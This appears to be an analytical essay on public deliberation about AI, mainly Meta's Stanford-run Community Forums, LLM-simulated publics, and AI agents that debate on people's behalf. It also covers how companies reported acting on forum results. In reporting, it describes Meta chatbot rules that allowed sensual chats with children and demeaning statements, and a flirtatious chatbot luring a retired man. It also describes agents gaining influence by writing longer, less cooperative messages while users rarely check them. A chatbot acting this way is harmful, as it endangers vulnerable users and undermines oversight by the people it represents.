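Jang and colleagues then checked whether the debate had caused the changes. They had the same simulated participants write three rounds of arguments without seeing anyone else's, and the results were within nine points of those from the debates. In another test, they showed each simulated participant an argument against its position and varied only the stated source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when told that the argument was their own earlier statement. With every model, fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. The models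 were mostly following their own text, even though the transcripts looked like people persuading one another.

The simulation was less extensive than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations and questions. Each simulated person was also based on only five facts. More detail might help, although in a separate test with Korean survey questions, adding a full life story to the basic demographics didn't bring the answers closer to the public's. In that test, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

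For a company, the biggest problem may be how much the models differ. A sponsor that could choose between a simulated public 29% in favour and one 89% in favour could get almost any starting opinion it wanted, and it would need to survey real people to find out which was right. Telling the simulated participants how their real counterparts had answered, which also requires a survey first, improved the results, but mainly because the simulated participants stuck to the side they were given.

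### Agents that deliberate for people

Other researchers still consult real people but delegate the discussion to AI agents. An agent interviews someone about a topic, then argues for their views in a debate with other people's agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because few people can spend a weekend on every policy that affects them, while an agent could represent them in hundreds of discussions. The agent could also take part in debates that would otherwise require technical training, or that depend on confidential information a company won't show the public.

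The failure in the Korean study may not extend to agents that speak for a person who has just told them their views. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 746 Americans each helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by sending an agent in their place, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. They also considered the agents about as fair as taking part directly.

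Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, but that figure fits only one of their three satisfaction measures. Their reported effects imply about 58% on the direct comparison and 40% on ratings given during the process. More importantly, the "direct" discussion was between one human and four AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegation with anything like a Deliberative Poll. Participants split evenly when asked to choose between an agent and a discussion with other humans.

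Delegation to agents also creates new kinds of inequality. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents won more for the people they represented if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also varied with the underlying model and was highest for agents based on Claude Opus 5. The Stanford platform gives everyone the same 45 seconds to speak. A forum of agents would need similar limits, and probably a rule that all agents run on the same model. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents as an "amplifier" of human input, not as a replacement for it.

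Evidence from a public website suggests that people may not supervise their agents closely. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where agents join discussions without asking the user each time, using what they remember from earlier interviews. Users can correct anything said in their name, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions.

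Low and colleagues also ask whether deliberation by AI agents can change the people they represent. If an agent changes its position after hearing the other side, its user may still hold the original view, and the result then describes an opinion that no human holds. Users in the DeepMind experiment changed their budgets by an average of 13.9 points after their agents' discussions, compared with 15.4 points after taking part directly. But the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with the discussion.

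People seem to want AI to help them decide more than they want it to stand in for them. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about community decisions in its Global Dialogues, and 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if they had a personalised AI report on how their household would be affected. An agent could prepare such a report before a Deliberative Poll and leave the discussion to its user.

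Simulated debates might also help organisers write better briefings. Jang and colleagues found that their simulated participants produced varied arguments for both sides even when their votes were badly wrong, though the researchers couldn't check whether real people would make the same arguments. Stanford's lab has transcripts of its forums, so it could simulate a debate on an old set of proposals and check whether the models produce the points that participants raised and the briefing had missed.

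## What companies did with the results

The clearest product change that Meta traces to a forum is mute assist, a tool in Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality app. Lokmat Times' *Meta's Horizon Worlds new feature lets you 'mute' people with foul language* (2023) reported the first test in October 2023, ten months after the forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse. Users picked a comfort level, and the software then either muted other people's expletives or offered what Meta's release notes called "a quick-access pop-up to the mute button".

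Meta now says the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to add mute assist to the tools it offers creators, the people who build Horizon's virtual worlds. The dates fit this claim, but Meta makes it in one sentence, without naming the proposal that participants supported or saying what it had planned before the forum. It didn't mention the forum in the release notes either. The claim is also about offering the tool to creators, so Meta could have come up with mute assist independently and used the findings only to decide who should get it.

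The forum's subject doesn't quite match the tool's either. Meta had the forum focus on closed virtual spaces, but it describes mute assist as speech detection for public worlds. Applying the findings this way is reasonable, because anyone who would accept automatic detection in a members-only space would presumably accept it in a public one. However, Meta hasn't published the reasoning that led it from the finding to the tool.

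### What Meta credits to the later forums

When the results of the 2023 chatbot forum came out, Broxmeyer wrote only that Meta's teams had been reviewing them. In a fuller account published later and updated in March 2026, Meta says the forum helped shape some of its "most foundational choices" in designing generative AI products.

The most concrete of these is a decision by a team of design and product experts to give AI agents "a more neutral user experience" by default. Meta does not name the product or give a date. "Neutral" could mean inoffensive, which about two thirds or more of the participants in each country wanted as the default, or it could mean less humanlike. Someone trying Meta's assistant today could not tell whether the company had kept to the decision, especially since Meta says this was the default "to start with".

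Meta also writes that participants' wish for transparency guided features "such as user notifications", but doesn't say which notifications. This fits the forum's strongest result, that people accepted much more from a chatbot when they knew what it was doing. Meta says the findings on memory informed its strategy, but doesn't say what the strategy is. Whether users can see and delete what a chatbot remembers is important because that version of memory had the most support. Meta also says that participants' concern for vulnerable users has informed its product strategy, but gives no example.

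Meta explains this vagueness by saying it deliberately asked about values, so that it could return to the answers over time and apply them to many products. That makes some sense, since a finding that people want notice can guide many decisions too small to announce. But asking about values also makes it nearly impossible to refute the claim that the answers influenced Meta's products, because almost anything Meta releases will be consistent with some value that participants endorsed in 2023.

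Meta has reported less about how it used the results of later forums. It calls the 2024 results a "helpful perspective" on attitudes to personalised AI but names no decision they affected. It hopes the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum can be a "blueprint" for further discussion among companies. For the forum on AI glasses, Meta reports only that its wearables teams receive briefings. In June 2026, mute assist was still the only product change mentioned on Meta's main page about the forums.

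Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 is similarly general. Its section on responsible AI states that consultations, including Community Forums on AI agents, "informed" Meta's work, but doesn't connect them to any of the models, safeguards or privacy features described nearby. The Industry-Wide Forum took place in November, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the year the report covers, though the 2024 forum had more time to influence Meta's work.

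In the same report, Meta is more specific about how it responded to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions. After the board made a recommendation on notifying users, Meta began giving people more detailed notice when it restricts their posts because a government has reported them as illegal. Meta's statements about the AI forums don't let a reader see what the advice concerned, what changed and whom it affected.

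In its release on the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said Meta would disclose more about how it was acting on results and would update that information throughout the year. The lab also planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. Meta's account of the 2023 forum provides some of the promised disclosure, but its accounts of the 2024 and 2025 forums mostly summarize what participants thought.

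### The other five companies

Cohere is the only one of the other five companies whose reaction to the results appears in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcements. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told the lab that participants' views "underscore the importance" of Cohere's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She didn't mention anything Cohere would do differently.

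PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft commented before the forum took place. Prakhar Mehrotra of PayPal told the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab that such efforts could help shape "the future of agentic commerce", meaning purchases that agents make for people. When DoorDash and Microsoft joined, the lab quoted Chris Roberts of DoorDash on the need for "meaningful public input" and Amanda Craig of Microsoft on better understanding public views. None of them promised to act on the results. The lab named Oracle in all three announcements but quoted nobody from it.

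Microsoft has since introduced controls very close to what participants wanted, which let organisations require approval before an agent takes a sensitive or irreversible action. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes these controls but doesn't connect them to the forum, and any engineer worried about irreversible mistakes might have designed them. Microsoft does credit a "multistakeholder workshop" with advice on its policies about what AI systems remember about users, but that probably doesn't refer to the forum, which was a weekend poll of 503 members of the public.

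| Company | Forum | What the company has said or done | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Metaverse, 2022 | Added mute assist to the tools for creators in Horizon | Named change |
| Meta | Chatbots, 2023 | Gave AI agents a more neutral default | Named change, but no product or date |
| Meta | Chatbots, 2023 | Used the findings to guide features such as user notifications | Named type of feature, but no specific change |
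| Meta | Chatbots, 2023 | Used the findings in its strategy on personalisation, memory and vulnerable users | General statement of influence |
| Meta | Agents, 2024 | Called the findings a helpful perspective | General statement |
| Meta | Agents, 2025 | Summarised the findings and hoped for more collaboration | General statement |
| Meta | Glasses, 2025 | Briefed its wearables teams | General statement of influence |
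| Cohere | Agents, 2025 | Said the results supported its existing priorities | General statement |
| Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash | Agents, 2025 | Expressed support before the forum | No record of using the results |
| Oracle | Agents, 2025 | Took part | No record of using the results |

The forum may have had an effect even though there is no record of one. Companies rarely explain where a feature came from, and the Industry-Wide Forum is only a year old. A manager at PayPal, for example, may well have read the findings and added a confirmation step to a payment agent without telling anyone. The public, including the 503 people who took part, has no way to know.

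### The chatbot rules that Reuters reported

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

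Jeff Horwitz, the journalist who obtained the document, told Hendrix in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta wrote it for its staff and for contractors who train the models, to look up what a chatbot may and may not do. If Meta turned a forum's general principles into instructions, one would expect to find them in a working manual like this.

In Meta's own forum nearly two years earlier, 73% to 78% of participants in each country had wanted chatbots to stop at friendly companionship, without romance. The participants were all adults, and none of the twelve questions that Chang and colleagues list singles out children, so this result doesn't establish that Meta ignored its participants. People who were reserved about romantic chatbots in general would very likely have objected more strongly to them for children, but Meta could have known that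 without a forum.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples in the manual were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. If so, the failure came less from misjudging public opinion than from several departments approving a manual that contradicted company policy.

Other parts of the document are closer to what the forum asked about. The standards otherwise banned hate speech, but they let Meta AI, the company's general assistant, write statements that demean people for their race. In 2023, no more than 41% of forum participants in any country thought an assistant should be free to say offensive things. Support was higher, between 42% and 51%, for allowing any chatbot to be offensive if the user knows, and a user who requests such a statement presumably does know. Even so, the results didn't show clear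 public support for this rule. Meta had no comment on it when Reuters asked.

Reuters also published a story about a retired man who never returned home from a trip to New York, where a flirtatious Meta chatbot had invited him. His case is more relevant to the forum's questions about romance than the rules on children are, because he was an adult. In its account of the 2023 forum, Meta says participants informed its approach to memory, which they mostly supported. The account lists no decision about romantic use, which participants were much more reserved about.

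Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children the same month Reuters asked about them. Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to share the updated document. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US Senator Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light" and demanded that the company preserve its records for Congress.

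According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), Meta later limited teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, and its spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Meta says in its human rights report that it also announced parental controls and a way for parents to see which topics their teenagers discuss with AI. The available evidence doesn't show that the forum led to these changes, which followed the news coverage that began because an outsider had read the manual.

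Siu, who helps run the forums, saw the story as a reason to hold more of them. A few weeks after it appeared, she wrote that small groups inside companies often decide such rules "behind closed doors", and asked what would happen if users helped to write them. She didn't discuss why Meta's two earlier forums on generative AI, held with her lab, hadn't prevented the problem. But she went further than the companies by writing that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

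### The dispute over agenda and legitimacy

Malkin, the researcher on citizens' assemblies, worries about the sponsor's control over the questions because choosing an agenda involves power. She told Democracy Technologies that it raises the issue of who has that power and how they want it to be seen. The publication adds that the timing of a company's consultation also matters. A forum on AI glasses that are already on sale can influence their settings, but not the company's decision to sell them.

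None of the guiding questions is about whether to release a product. Participants could say in the discussion that companies should hold back agents until the agents make fewer mistakes, but a company reading the answers to the guiding questions would learn only how to build the agent.

Organisers reply that outsiders such as the Collective Intelligence Project vet the briefing materials. Vetting protects against a sponsor describing its favourite option more attractively than the others, but it does much less to stop a sponsor from leaving an option out, unless the reviewers can add proposals as well as correct them.

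A company that has already decided to sell a product, and wouldn't change its mind, also has a fair practical reason to leave the release decision out, since asking participants about it would waste their time. But leaving it out limits what the company may claim afterwards. Meta can say that the public advised it on how agents should behave, but it can't treat the forums as public consent to agents.

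The companies hope to gain legitimacy from the forums. When the lab announced the Industry-Wide Forum, it listed better "product market fit" and "trust and legitimacy with users" among the expected benefits. Learning what customers want is harmless enough, but seeking legitimacy is more troublesome because a company can gain some just by holding the event. Five of the six companies publicly praised the Industry-Wide Forum before participants had discussed anything. Participants in earlier forums also came away with a more positive view of AI, which benefits a sponsor whether or not it changes a product.

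A reader commenting on the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement that it was joining made this criticism more bluntly, writing that users already distrust these organisations and that partnering with them "isn't something to brag about". One comment isn't evidence of public opinion, but the groups that vet the materials do risk their reputations on a process whose outcome they don't control.

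The project says it takes part because companies are already deploying agents, so "decisions are de facto being made". On this view, the alternative to an imperfect forum is usually no public input, which is the strongest defence of the forums as they stand. A product manager who learns that most people want to approve an agent's payments is better informed, even if nobody can force the company to add an approval step.

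The Behavioural Insights Team also defends the method as feasible and says it produces "concrete and actionable recommendations", but it has a financial interest because it sells help with running forums. The best evidence that recommendations are actionable would be companies acting on them, and there is little record of companies doing so.

Broxmeyer defends publication by saying that other companies, researchers and governments can use the results too. This argument is convincing for the 2023 forum, because its detailed ratings let outsiders compare Meta's decisions with what participants wanted. It is less convincing for the Industry-Wide Forum, because the published summaries contain no percentages.

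Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president for AI policy, sees an advantage in several firms sharing a forum, since agents can then respond to people's needs "across the industry". Sharing should also make it harder for one company to slant the agenda towards its own product. But all six companies stand to gain if people use agents, so adding a fifth or sixth firm does little to raise the chance that someone will propose delaying agents. Sharing also spreads responsibility for responding to the results. If participants ask for final approval of payments and nothing happens, each company can reasonably assume that the request was meant mainly for the others.

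Stanford's CDDRL sets a higher standard than any sponsor does, writing that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and "to understand the reasons for its adoption". The forums let a sample of the public discuss a policy, but only the company can explain what it decided and why.

### What a firmer commitment would involve

Meta had not agreed to any specific follow-up to the 2023 forum, but Kris Rose, then its head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". Rose accepted that people would want to see whether the company was committed to using the results. Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta could promise a specific response before each forum. It noted that governments that consult citizens' assemblies also find it difficult to make a meaningful promise without giving up too much power.

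Meta already accepts binding decisions from one outside body, the Oversight Board. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust and has pledged to carry out the board's rulings on particular posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. The board's broader recommendations are not binding. For example, Meta rejected its advice to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted threats of violence against his opponents. The disagreement was public, so people could criticize the company for it.

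A similar promise about a forum could be binding in a narrow sense. Before the event, the company would state publicly which decision was at stake, which proposal would settle it and how much support that proposal needed. For instance, Meta might promise to turn off romantic roleplay by default in any country where most participants wanted chatbots limited to friendship.

The exact terms of the promise would matter a great deal. On the 2023 results, it would have applied in all four countries. If Meta had instead promised to act wherever most participants opposed letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, the promise would have applied only in Germany, by about one percentage point. A company that could choose between these rules after seeing the results would be committing to little.

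Binding promises also have drawbacks. The samples have weaknesses, so it would be hard to justify letting participants decide what millions of other people may use. A company that had to follow the result might also ask only questions where it would accept any answer, which would make the agenda problem worse.

Companies would avoid most of this if they promised to respond to proposals in a way outsiders could audit. By a fixed date, the company would say whether it had accepted, rejected or postponed each proposal, give its reasons, and name any product affected. Six months or a year later, an independent auditor would check those answers against the company's internal rules and the products themselves. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it asked the public about its rules for chatbots and then reported which changes it had adopted, deferred or rejected.

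The auditor would need to read documents like the one Reuters obtained. A public statement that chatbots protect vulnerable users is of little value if the manual for the people who train them permits the opposite, and only someone with access to both can notice the contradiction. If an auditor had compared the 2023 findings with the Content Risk Standards, they would have had an obvious reason to ask about the passage on demeaning statements. They would probably have noticed the passages on children too, although the forum hadn't covered them.

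Meta accepts outside assessment of other matters, such as how it handles government requests to restrict content. The Global Network Initiative, a group that works on free expression and privacy, carries out these assessments periodically. In 2025 its board found that Meta had made "good faith efforts" to follow the group's principles, with improvement over time. An auditor checking what a company did with a forum's results would have to be more specific, so that participants could learn, for example, whether the chatbot they use now asks before it remembers something.

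Siu wants policymakers to create frameworks that give companies an incentive to hold deliberations. Rewarding companies just for holding forums could produce more general statements that the forums influenced them, so it would be better to reward companies for responding to the proposals. For example, a regulator could give a company credit for public consultation only after it had published its answer to each proposal and let an auditor see the rules that followed.
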